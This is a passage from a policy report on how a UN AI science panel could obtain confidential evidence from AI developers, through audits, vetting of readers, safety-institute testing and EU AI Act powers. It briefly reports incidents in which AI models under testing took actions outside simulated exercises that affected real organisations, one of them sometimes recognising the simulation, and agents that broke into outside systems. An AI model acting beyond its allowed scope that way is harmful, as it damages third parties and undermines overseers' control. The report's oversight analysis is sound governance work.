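A panel would mainly use such proofs to confirm that it had tested the model the developer named. The proofs cannot show that this was the company's most capable model, since a developer could commit to a weaker one and still produce valid proofs. They are even less help in measuring the speed of research, because a proof about a model's output doesn't show how many experiments the staff completed or how much computing power they had.

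### Checking what the developer left out

Suppose AI has doubled the output of four of a company's ten research teams and made no difference to the other six. If the company provides records from only those four, a panel could examine genuine records in a secure room and still overestimate AI's effect. A clean team would read the same records, an enclave would compute an accurate average of them, and a cryptographic proof would not reveal the other six teams. Evaluators inside the company have a better chance of discovering the omission, because they may meet people from the missing teams or see systems that nobody prepared for them.

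Random sampling can help if the experts draw from a list that the company did not write for the review. The software that assigns work to a company's computers usually keeps an automatic log. The experts could pick 50 research jobs at random from this log and look for each one in the company's experiment count. If the company had left out 5% of its jobs, the experts would have a 92% chance of catching at least one omission, or 64% if they checked only 20 jobs.

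The company might also have removed jobs from the log or run them elsewhere. To check this, experts can compare the log with all the computing power that the company owns or rents, a method called compute accounting. If the logged jobs accounted for only 70% of that capacity, the experts would ask what the rest was doing. It might simply have been serving customers. Brundage and colleagues say that compute accounting is technically difficult, and that auditors at the lower assurance levels will probably have to rely on what the company tells them.

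Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down. Experts should choose whom to interview from a full staff list, and could ask several people separately how AI had changed their work. A researcher on one of the six missing teams might say AI had changed very little. Charnock and colleagues recommend combining interviews with documents and direct access to systems, so that evaluators can check one source against another. They also caution that employees may hold back when an outsider is present. Experts could also compare the company's internal figures with what it has told investors and the public.

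Unannounced visits would give a company less time to tidy its records, and nuclear and food inspectors already use them. But a panel would find them hard to arrange because vetting people and preparing computers takes time. The experts could get some of the same benefit by announcing the visit but waiting until they arrived to say which months and teams they wanted to examine.

A panel that finds a gap in a company's records should ask for an explanation before concluding that the company hid something. For example, METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of the agent activity they were investigating at OpenAI was missing from the transcripts, because of system resets and runs that had ended early.

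If a company refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count the refusal against it (an "adverse inference"). They also recommend protected channels, and even rewards, for employees who report missing evidence. A panel could respond to a refusal without legal powers by writing that it could not confirm the company's claim because it had seen records from only four of the ten teams.

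## Who would be let in, and on what terms?

Each of these methods needs readers whom both the panel and the developer accept, and the UN did not choose its 40 members with secret material in mind. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* asked for an application form and a CV of up to three pages. Neither the call nor the resolution that created the panel mentioned a security check. The position is unpaid, so members are likely to have other jobs, some at companies that a developer would see as rivals. One member, Joelle Barral, is a senior director for research and engineering at Google DeepMind, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026).

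### All 40 members, a subgroup or outside experts

If all 40 members could read a developer's records, everyone responsible for the finding would have seen the evidence. But many of them have no expertise in company budgets or training logs, and more readers would raise the risk of a leak. If each reader had a 1% chance of leaking something in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33% with 40 readers and 5% with five.

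A standing subgroup of about five would be easier to accept. The UN General Assembly allows the panel to form working groups "as needed" and choose their members. The panel could pick people with the right skills and no stake in any developer, vet them once, and send them to several companies. They could then compare the companies' records using the same definitions. The drawback for a developer is that the same people would also know its competitors' secrets.

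The panel would need to decide how much say a developer has over who is let in. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, needs a state's consent before it can designate an individual inspector there. Charnock and colleagues note that this is partly to protect industrial secrets. A developer could have a similar right to object to a named reader. The developer should have to give a reason, and the panel should choose the replacement, because otherwise the developer could reject people until it got a sympathetic group. A developer could still end the review by objecting to everyone, since nothing obliges it to take part.

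The third option is for the panel to write the questions and have outside experts, such as METR's staff, answer them. These experts may already have the technical skills and a working relationship with the developer. However, few organisations can do this work, and they may soften their criticism if they depend on the same companies for future access. The panel would also have to take their answers largely on trust. Its mandate lets it consult outside experts only "informally", so another organisation might have to sign the contract.

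A combination of panel members and outside evaluators would probably work best for a question such as how much AI is speeding up research. A few panel members could lead the review and interview staff, and the evaluators could help them interpret the technical records.

### Reporting to colleagues who have not seen the records

Suppose five members have read several developers' records. They could give the other 35 a range for the research speed-up, their confidence in it, and a list of the kinds of records they saw. They should also list what they asked for and did not get.

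The other members would want to ask questions, but answers that are harmless individually can together reveal a secret. If the range were 40% to 80%, someone might ask whether only one company was below 50%, and then whether it was the largest one. The readers could reduce this risk by collecting questions in writing and considering what the answers would reveal together.

The panel would also have to decide to whom it should attribute the finding of a confidential review. Tucker and colleagues criticise its July report for presenting a broad consensus while noting only that "no member endorses every point". The panel could attribute the confidential finding to the five readers, publish any disagreement among them, and explain that the other members had reviewed only the method.

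### What the readers would agree to

**Identity and security checks.** Security vetting is usually done by governments, which is awkward for an international panel. A Chinese member would probably not want to be investigated by American intelligence, nor an American member by Chinese intelligence. Confirming a reader's identity, employers and sources of income might be enough for access to trade secrets. Hazardous information would justify stricter checks, and some governments might insist on running their own.

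**Declarations of interest.** Panel members must disclose conflicts of interest throughout their term. Under the United Nations regulations for experts on mission, the Secretary-General can also ask them for a financial statement. A member whose company or investments could benefit from their UN position must sell the interest or withdraw from the matter. This rule would probably keep an employee with shares in one developer from reading another's budgets. But the UN must keep the financial statements confidential and may use them only to judge conflicts, so a developer could not see them. People given access to a developer's material would have to make a separate declaration for that developer.

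**Nondisclosure.** Each reader would personally sign an agreement, as outside members of European Central Bank inspection teams do. It should state when each duty ends, with longer terms for hazardous information. It should also treat the other 35 members as outsiders, because UN rules allow disclosure in the course of normal duties and a reader might otherwise think those duties include briefing a fellow member. In return, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope, an arrangement called a "safe harbor". They also want agreements to preserve any legal rights to report wrongdoing.

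**Cooling-off periods.** For a year after some senior bank examiners leave their agency, US law bars them from paid work with a bank they examined. The Federal Reserve's rule, published in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, covers anyone who was a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last 12 months in the job. It bars them from working for the bank as an employee, officer, director or consultant. A similar one-year rule keeps senior auditors from taking senior financial jobs at a client.

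These rules mainly stop people from going easy on a company that might hire them, but they do not stop a bank examiner from joining a rival bank, which is what a developer would worry about. A panel would therefore need to restrict its members from joining either the developer or its competitors. That would rule out most of the leading AI companies for a year, which is a lot to ask of an unpaid computer scientist. The panel might have to choose people who plan to stay in universities or government, or find money to compensate those who do not.

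The panel would also have to define who is covered. US banking agencies had to define "senior examiner" when they drafted their rules (*One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners*, Federal Register, 2005). The Federal Reserve's definition depends partly on whether someone routinely deals with the bank's staff. It would make more sense for a panel's definition to depend on what a person had read. Someone who spent two days reading a developer's research plans could be more useful to a rival than someone who spent months interviewing its safety team.

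**The right to publish.** The agreement should let the developer correct errors and ask for specified kinds of secret to be removed, within a fixed period. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control, so that a company cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings but not of the fact that a review took place. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but a science panel should probably refuse it, because companies with poor results could withdraw and the published findings would then cover only the others. A clause that let a developer dictate the panel's wording might also breach UN experts' promise not to take instructions from anyone outside the organisation.

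A US bank examiner who takes a prohibited job can face a ban from banking of up to five years and a civil penalty of up to $250,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 12, §1820*. The ban is possible because regulators control who may work in banking. The UN has no such control over who works at AI companies, and the panel's founding resolution does not include a procedure for removing a member. A developer would therefore mostly have to sue for breach of contract, which may be difficult if the person has immunity.

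### Immunity and court orders

UN experts on mission receive the legal immunities they need to do their work, which cover their official acts even after they leave. Under the regulations, immunity does not excuse them from meeting private obligations, which would presumably include a nondisclosure agreement. But if there is a dispute, only the Secretary-General can decide whether immunity applies and whether to waive it. He may consider the views of the body that appointed the expert, in this case the General Assembly.

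Whether immunity applied would depend on the breach. If a panel member sold a developer's plans to a competitor, the Secretary-General would have little reason to treat the sale as an official act, because UN rules forbid experts to use what they learn for private gain. If a member instead put a confidential figure in the panel's report because they thought governments needed to know it, the case for immunity would be much stronger. The developer might then be unable to enforce its contract in any court, even if the contract was valid.

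One solution would be for the UN to sign the agreement too, and set out in advance how it would handle an alleged breach. Another would be to use outside experts without UN status. Their own employer should then sign the contract, because consultants the UN hires may also count as experts on mission.

Courts can also order the disclosure of confidential material. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a security consultant's forensic report on a data breach at the bank. That order was to the company, but a court could also order evaluators to hand over their notes or reports. For example, investors suing a developer might want a panel's notes on whether managers had exaggerated how much AI was speeding up research.

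UN immunity might protect notes held by a panel member, though the regulations also require experts to honour the orders of competent courts. Notes held by an outside evaluator or a private escrow agent would probably be easier to obtain. The agreement could require whoever receives a court order to tell the developer, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep the material confidential. Readers could also leave exact figures at the company and record only what they need to defend their conclusion. That would limit what a court order could expose, but give the company more control over the evidence if someone later challenged the finding.

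### The dispute over donors and interests

A developer deciding whether to admit panel members would look at who funds them, and the UN panel's funding became controversial in 2026. Its July report listed its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with money from the technology sector. Tucker and colleagues objected in Tech Policy Press that the panel had not published the amounts, any conditions, how much of the support was in kind, or members' individual declarations of interest. They said these omissions were not evidence that donors had captured the panel.

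The criticism about money has some support in the panel's founding resolution, which calls for voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency". A list of donors arguably falls short of that. The resolution does not require the UN to publish members' declarations. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency puts declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. They want the UN panel to publish declarations, set up a committee with rules on when members must withdraw, and pool its donations so that no government's money pays for a particular output.

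The critics disclosed connections of their own. Virginia Dignum, one of the article's five authors, had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press has received money from the Omidyar Network.

In September, the British outlet Byline Times published a more serious accusation. Ahmed (2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assesses. The article is headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*. A conflict of interest gives readers reason to ask how the panel manages it, though it does not show that anyone changed a finding. In its FAQ, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points to two safeguards: members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests.

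It is also unclear who should write stricter rules. The IPCC's assembly of member states decides its conflict-of-interest policy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, but the UN's AI panel has no such assembly.

The panel could start by publishing declarations of interest from the people who would read the confidential records. Five readers could publish theirs, including who funds their institutes, without waiting for all 40 members to agree. A developer might still reject a reader whose institute depends on a rival's investor, but it would have to base that decision on public facts.

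### Narrow selection or regional balance

States disagreed about the panel's membership from the start. When the General Assembly appointed the 40 experts, the European Union stressed scientific excellence and integrity, while Iran wanted developing countries to have a voice, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. The United States objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen members, the Inquirer reported, and said it would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the selection had followed an independent review by three UN bodies.

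A narrow group would be easier for developers to accept and could consist entirely of people who know how AI research works. It might also be the only legal option. The US order that led Anthropic to disable two models in June required the company to block all foreign nationals, even its own employees, according to Rudaw. The UN panel can have at most two members of any nationality. If a similar order covered a developer's research records, no more than two panel members could read them.

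But governments outside the group might reject two Americans' account of an American company. Readers from other countries might also ask different questions, such as whether a company's figures cover staff in its overseas offices.

The European Commission sought 60 experts for the scientific panel that advises the EU's AI regulator (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*). They had to be independent of every AI provider, and 80% had to come from the EU or four associated countries. That regional quota suits a panel that serves a European regulator, but a UN panel could not reserve most of its places for one region and still claim to speak to all governments.

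A compromise would be to exclude members with conflicts of interest before choosing one reader from each of the UN's five regions. The panel has members from all five, but some regions might have few people with the right technical background, so outside evaluators could help with the technical work. If a government blocked one of the readers, the panel could continue with four and report which region had no reader. Governments would still learn more than they know now, although those in the missing region might give the finding less weight.

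## Could a panel use the access that safety institutes already have?

A panel without the staff and money to examine developers itself could turn to the government bodies that already test developers' models. Developers give two of these bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), pre-deployment access, which lets them test models before release. Neither appears to have an arrangement for sharing confidential findings with a science panel.

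### What the British and American institutes see

UK AISI depends on developers' cooperation, so the depth of its access varies. Britain had not announced mandatory pre-deployment testing by August 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In 2025 the institute's staff spent months attacking the safeguards OpenAI had built against biological misuse of two products. They had custom configurations and non-public testing resources, and met with the company about once a week, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

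Developers remove safeguards for some tests, because a model's refusals of dangerous requests may make its capabilities hard to measure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own report on the incident in August 2026.

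Other findings reach the public through the developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's technical report on a model it released in September, includes a summary of UK AISI's results. The institute could read the model's raw reasoning, which ordinary users do not see, but it had limited time and could not finish its tests of how easily a monitoring system would catch the model misbehaving. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had access to the same model for three days.

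CAISI is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has agreements with five developers. It signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. NIST's announcement does not cover who may publish the results or whether CAISI may share them with foreign or international bodies.

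Both institutes mainly study models. Neither is known to collect the budgets and staff records that a panel would need to measure the pace of research inside a company.

### What the institutes share with one another

The institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

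The network has published three joint testing exercises. In the first, members tested a model on two software platforms and compared their methods (Singapore AISI, *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*). In the second, in February 2025, members examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

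Nine members took part in the third exercise, and the network published the results in July 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list the United States as a participant. Singapore led one half, which tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. France and Kenya contributed new material to a set of about 1,500 tasks, and six members translated the tasks and annotated the results. One of the two agents behaved safely in at most 57% of cases in any language, and the other in at most 35%. Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, but they disagreed with human graders 23% and 28% of the time.

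In the other half, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open-source models hacking tasks. Five members then analysed the transcripts and found faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have been too low.

The members therefore shared tasks, translations and transcripts, and they split the work of interpreting them. But the tasks came mostly from public benchmarks, the published results do not name the models, and the main aim was to improve testing methods. UK AISI does not describe any exchange of unreleased models or developers' documents.

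Agreements between pairs of countries go further. The British and American institutes agreed to share access to models and exchange staff, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a May 2026 agreement to share information on the capabilities of advanced AI. These agreements are between close allies, but a UN panel would include experts from countries that neither side trusts.

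### Three routes to a panel

An institute could share its results with the panel, run tests the panel requests, or take on one of the panel's experts as temporary staff. The table shows whose consent each option would probably need. For models made in the United States, the US government might also have to agree.

| Route | What the panel would get | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on results | Scores and summaries, perhaps with transcripts | The institute, the developer, and anyone else who supplied confidential test material |
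| Testing on request | Answers to the panel's own questions | The institute, and the developer if the test needs special access |
| Secondment | A first-hand view for one or two experts | The institute and its government, the developer, the panel and the expert's employer |

### Passing on results

Suppose UK AISI has given four developers' unreleased models the same 100 research tasks, and the UN panel asks for the scores. The institute would probably have to ask each developer first, because a developer supplies its model for an agreed purpose, which is unlikely to include informing a UN body. A developer may also notice risks in sharing its scores that the institute would miss. For example, a rival might infer from an unusually high score on one type of task what the company had been training the model to do. And because British testing is voluntary, a developer whose scores were shared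 without its consent could withhold its next model.

Under this rule, usually called originator control, whoever first supplied the information decides where it may go next. Intelligence agencies follow it, and bank supervisors often need similar consent before passing on one another's data. The rule applies at every step, so if UK AISI told its Australian counterpart about an unreleased model, the Australians would normally need Britain's permission to tell the panel, and Britain would need the developer's.

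One test result can have several originators. In a biology test, the developer supplies the model, the institute may have written the questions, and a defence laboratory may have contributed classified material. The institute might refuse to release the questions even if the developer had no objection. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute, in a paper for the network, argued that evaluators should explain their aims and methods but withhold hazardous datasets and details of how to bypass safeguards. Part of the reason is that developers might train future models on leaked questions, making the test useless.

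It would be better for developers to agree before testing that certain results will go to the panel, for example 30 days after a model's release. A developer that has already seen its scores could release the good ones and block the rest. The same agreement could let vetted readers see transcripts while keeping the test questions at the institute. The institute could also combine results from several developers, as UK AISI does in its public trends report, though the panel would then learn less about each developer.

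### Testing at a panel's request

If the panel wrote the question, neither the developer nor the institute would choose the evidence alone. The panel might ask for every leading model to attempt the same 100 research tasks, with the same tools and computing budget. An institute could run many such tests on released models through the interface that ordinary customers use, if the developer's terms of service allowed it. It would need the developer's help to test an unreleased model, remove safeguards or read a model's full reasoning.

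Ordinary access can leave large gaps in the evidence. OpenAI reported that when UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that users should receive were missing from long cybersecurity runs. A panel using that interface might see that the model had failed a task but be unable to tell why.

The panel would also have to specify the test in detail. In the network's third exercise, one model became less accurate when the testers increased the randomness of its answers, while another barely changed. Doubling the limit on how much text the models could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes, though UK AISI cautions that more capable models might need a higher limit. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the institute has since warned that lower-budget tests can understate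 a model's cybersecurity capabilities. A panel that requested a test without funding it might therefore get a falsely reassuring result.

The panel would find it harder to get the institutes' time than their agreement in principle. UK AISI could not complete all its own tests of GPT-6 Astra before release, and a request from the panel would compete with such tests. The panel could ask for its tests to run after release, when there is less time pressure. It could not then warn governments before a model was in wide use, but a panel that reports once a year is not well suited to that anyway.

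The network could also run a panel's test as a joint exercise. If institutes in Kenya, Japan and France all obtained similar scores, governments that distrust Britain or the United States might accept the result more readily. This would work best with released models, because a developer might not want to give ten governments access to an unreleased one.

### Seconding experts

A panel expert who spent three months at UK AISI could read full transcripts, question the people who designed the tests, and learn which tests they had abandoned. The British-American agreement on exchanging staff is a precedent, though it covers only exchanges between two governments. The expert would probably need a British security check, and the developers would have to agree to let them read the material.

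The expert would also owe duties to two organisations, and those duties could conflict. UN experts promise not to take outside instructions, but an institute may expect temporary staff to follow its managers' orders. The panel could avoid this conflict by sending someone who is not a member, or by having a member observe the work without joining the staff. In either case, the expert could tell the panel only what the institute and the developer had cleared. The expert might be able to say that a summary was fair but not give the details that persuaded them.

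Nationality could rule out many candidates. Under US export rules, letting a foreign national use a controlled technology can count as exporting it, even inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warned that these "deemed exports" could include foreign employees' or contractors' use of a restricted model. A Brazilian expert at CAISI might therefore need a US licence, and one at UK AISI might need both US and British approval.

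### When governments restrict access

The US government limited foreign access to new models several times in 2026. In June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government barred foreign nationals from using them. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) described the order as the first export control on specific AI models. UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but the order did not exempt Britain. The order gave no details of the security concern behind it, so a panel that lost access in this way might be unable to explain why.

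At first, even the United States' allies in the G7, a group of large democracies, were not going to get the models, according to a report relayed in Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026). Later in June, Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American companies, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

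The restrictions reached UK AISI in September. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time when it launched Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model is dated 1 September and cites outside testing by METR, an American organisation. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with UK AISI's findings in its system card. A panel that relied on UK AISI that week would have had evidence about GPT-6 Astra but none about Mythos 5.1.

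Later that month, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the United States may have finished testing GPT-6 Astra earlier, or OpenAI may have shared it before the request.

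In October, the administration reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. The change lets developers share models with Britain again but does not require it. If the US government hesitated to let a close ally test models early, it would probably be more reluctant to let results reach a UN panel with Chinese and Russian members. The panel could reduce this risk by asking for written results soon after each test, because it would keep those scores even if use of the model were later banned.

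### Which governments the institutes serve

The network's ten members represent 35 of the UN's 193 member states, even counting every EU country. China, India and Russia are not members. Kenya is the only African member, and Latin America has none. Some countries outside the network have research centres, but these may have to work from public documents. For example, a centre at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, assessed how open and verifiable Anthropic's published report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was, but did not test the models (*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

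The institutes also choose their tests to suit their own governments. NIST says that CAISI's agreements help American officials understand the state of international competition in AI, and much of CAISI's testing concerns national security. A panel would be more interested in questions such as whether safeguards work in Swahili or Hindi, which CAISI may have little reason to study. UK AISI may be a more willing partner, since an early description gave its mission as informing "governments", in the plural. UK AISI said this meant giving them an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced systems are.

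### How independent the evidence would be

An institute's findings are more independent than a developer's, because the institute chooses its own tests and has no product to sell. But a summary of those findings would still be second-hand for the panel. When OpenAI included UK AISI's results in its system card, readers received them through both AISI and OpenAI.

A panel could misread a result if details are lost before it reaches them. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside a simulated exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. A panel that received only the first figure might conclude that the model ignores clear limits. If it received only the second, it might miss how much the model's behaviour depends on careful instructions. OpenAI published both figures, along with the institute's warning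 that the model sometimes recognised the simulation.

The panel would have stronger evidence if it could read the exact instructions and a random sample of transcripts. Two of its experts could score the sample and compare their scores with the institute's. That would catch careless grading, and the network's trouble with automated graders suggests this is a real risk. The panel still could not tell whether the developer had supplied its best model. Testing on request or secondment would not solve this either, because the institutes themselves depend on what developers give them.

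Access to transcripts would matter most when an institute has its own conduct to defend. In the Mythos 5 incident, UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time, and Anthropic had trained the model. Both organisations have published accounts of what went wrong. A panel that had no part in the test could write its own account if it could read the nine transcripts.

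## Could law require developers to admit a panel?

A developer that voluntarily lets a safety institute test its models can stop at any time. A law could remove that choice. Neither the UN panel nor the General Assembly, which created it, can make such a law. The Assembly's resolutions on matters like AI are recommendations to states and do not bind companies. The UN Security Council can impose duties on states, but the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, can each veto its decisions.

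Companies must follow the laws of the countries where they operate, which leaves two legal routes to access. States could sign a treaty promising to make their developers admit the panel, or a single country could require developers to give evidence to a regulator and allow the regulator to share it with the panel.

### What a treaty would have to do

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty can reach private companies. Its members promise to let international inspectors into chemical plants, including privately owned ones, and each member has to pass national laws that make this possible. The treaty took effect in 1997. The United States passed its law in 1998, and inspectors first visited American industrial plants in 2000. The American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

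An AI treaty could work the same way. It would need to define which companies it covered, which records the experts could ask for and how a company could object. Each member would then write those duties into its own law. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, commits states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not commit them to open companies to outside experts.

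A treaty without the United States would do little to open records that American companies keep there. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security. She acknowledged that the US government opposes international regulation because it fears harm to innovation. Even if the US dropped its opposition, the chemical weapons case suggests that the UN panel would publish several annual reports before the first inspection.

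### How the EU's panel can request information

Among existing national and regional laws, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to admit a panel. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the Act, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises it. The Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

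Article 91 of the Act lets the EU panel ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. The Commission appoints a lead expert, called a rapporteur, and up to two contributors for a task.
2. The rapporteur drafts a request, and at least a third of the panel must authorise it. With 60 members, that means 20.
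3. The request has to show that the rapporteur cannot do the task without the information, and that it asks for no more than the task needs.
4. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. The two weeks start again if it asks the rapporteur for more detail.
5. If the AI Office agrees, it may prepare a demand for the Commission to send to the developer.
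6. The rapporteur and contributors read the reply through a secure system.

If the AI Office rejects the request, it must give the panel its reasons, but the regulation does not provide for an appeal. The third step could also be difficult, because the experts would have to justify asking for particular budgets or experiment counts before they knew how the company kept those records.

### Who can test a model, and what happens if a developer refuses

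Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied with the law. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. It can ask to query the model or for deeper access, including to source code.

The Commission can appoint independent experts from the panel or elsewhere to carry out the evaluation. They must have relevant expertise and be independent of every AI provider. For panel members, independence means having no job or contract with a provider that could affect their judgement. If the Commission also applies the rule strictly to outside experts, it might exclude some of the most experienced evaluators because their organisations have agreements with developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and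 Proceedings Implementing Act* describes further rules on choosing these experts and how developers must provide access. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026.

The panel can press for an evaluation by issuing a "qualified alert" about a model. This takes a simple majority, or 31 of 60 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act on the alert or close it. The Commission pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members aren't paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative.

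A developer that ignores a demand, gives misleading answers or withholds access to a model risks a fine. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR. The developer can see the Commission's file, respond to its preliminary findings and challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act provide for access to documents, information and models. They do not give experts a right to work in a developer's offices or interview its researchers, which an embedded assessment would involve. A panel studying the pace of research would probably want to do both.

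### Would EU law let the evidence reach the UN?

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The EU panel's members also sign a confidentiality declaration and must follow the professional secrecy rule in the EU's founding treaties. That rule still applies after they leave the panel, and it specifically covers companies' costs, which presumably include a developer's computing budget.

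The Commission can dismiss an expert who breaks these rules. A developer harmed by a leak could also sue the EU for damages in the EU's own courts, whereas the UN's immunities might prevent a similar claim against the UN.

The same rules would keep a developer's records from the UN panel. Under Article 78, the Commission and EU member states may exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. The UN panel is not a regulator and does not belong to any country. An expert who sat on both panels could not pass the information to the UN panel either, because a rapporteur must promise to use it only for the stated task. The EU would probably have to amend the Act to share such records with the UN panel.

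The EU panel can publish its opinions, though, and the UN panel could cite them. The published versions must leave out trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would disclose the EU's "strategic interests". An opinion could perhaps give a range for the research speed-up across several companies. The UN panel would then rely on three readers appointed by the EU, whom governments elsewhere might not trust.

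### How the Commission has used its powers

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could engage with developers only informally (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) and went to dozens of companies (Boursorama, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026).

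A harder case followed after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By 6 December both had replied, and the Commission was still assessing their answers. It might open formal investigations that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

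The EU panel is not publicly known to have prompted any of these requests, and it has had little time to do so. Virkkunen addressed it on 9 October, at a special meeting about the incidents, and its members did not meet in person until 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The procedure that would most interest a UN panel therefore appears to be untested.

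It is also unclear how much of a company's internal work the Act covers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

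The scope of the research exemption will matter to anyone measuring the pace of AI research, because most of the relevant records concern unreleased models and the work of a company's own researchers. The AI Office could argue that faster research raises the risk of losing control of AI, one of the systemic risks developers must address. But if the courts read the exemption broadly, a developer might be able to withhold those records altogether.

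The AI Office's capacity is limited too. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. They would have to process the panel's requests while investigating companies.

### How researchers get data from online platforms

Article 40 of another EU law, the Digital Services Act, sets out a procedure for giving outside researchers a company's internal data. It applies to very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher might use it to study how a platform's recommendation system spreads videos about eating disorders. The procedure has been running since 29 October 2025.

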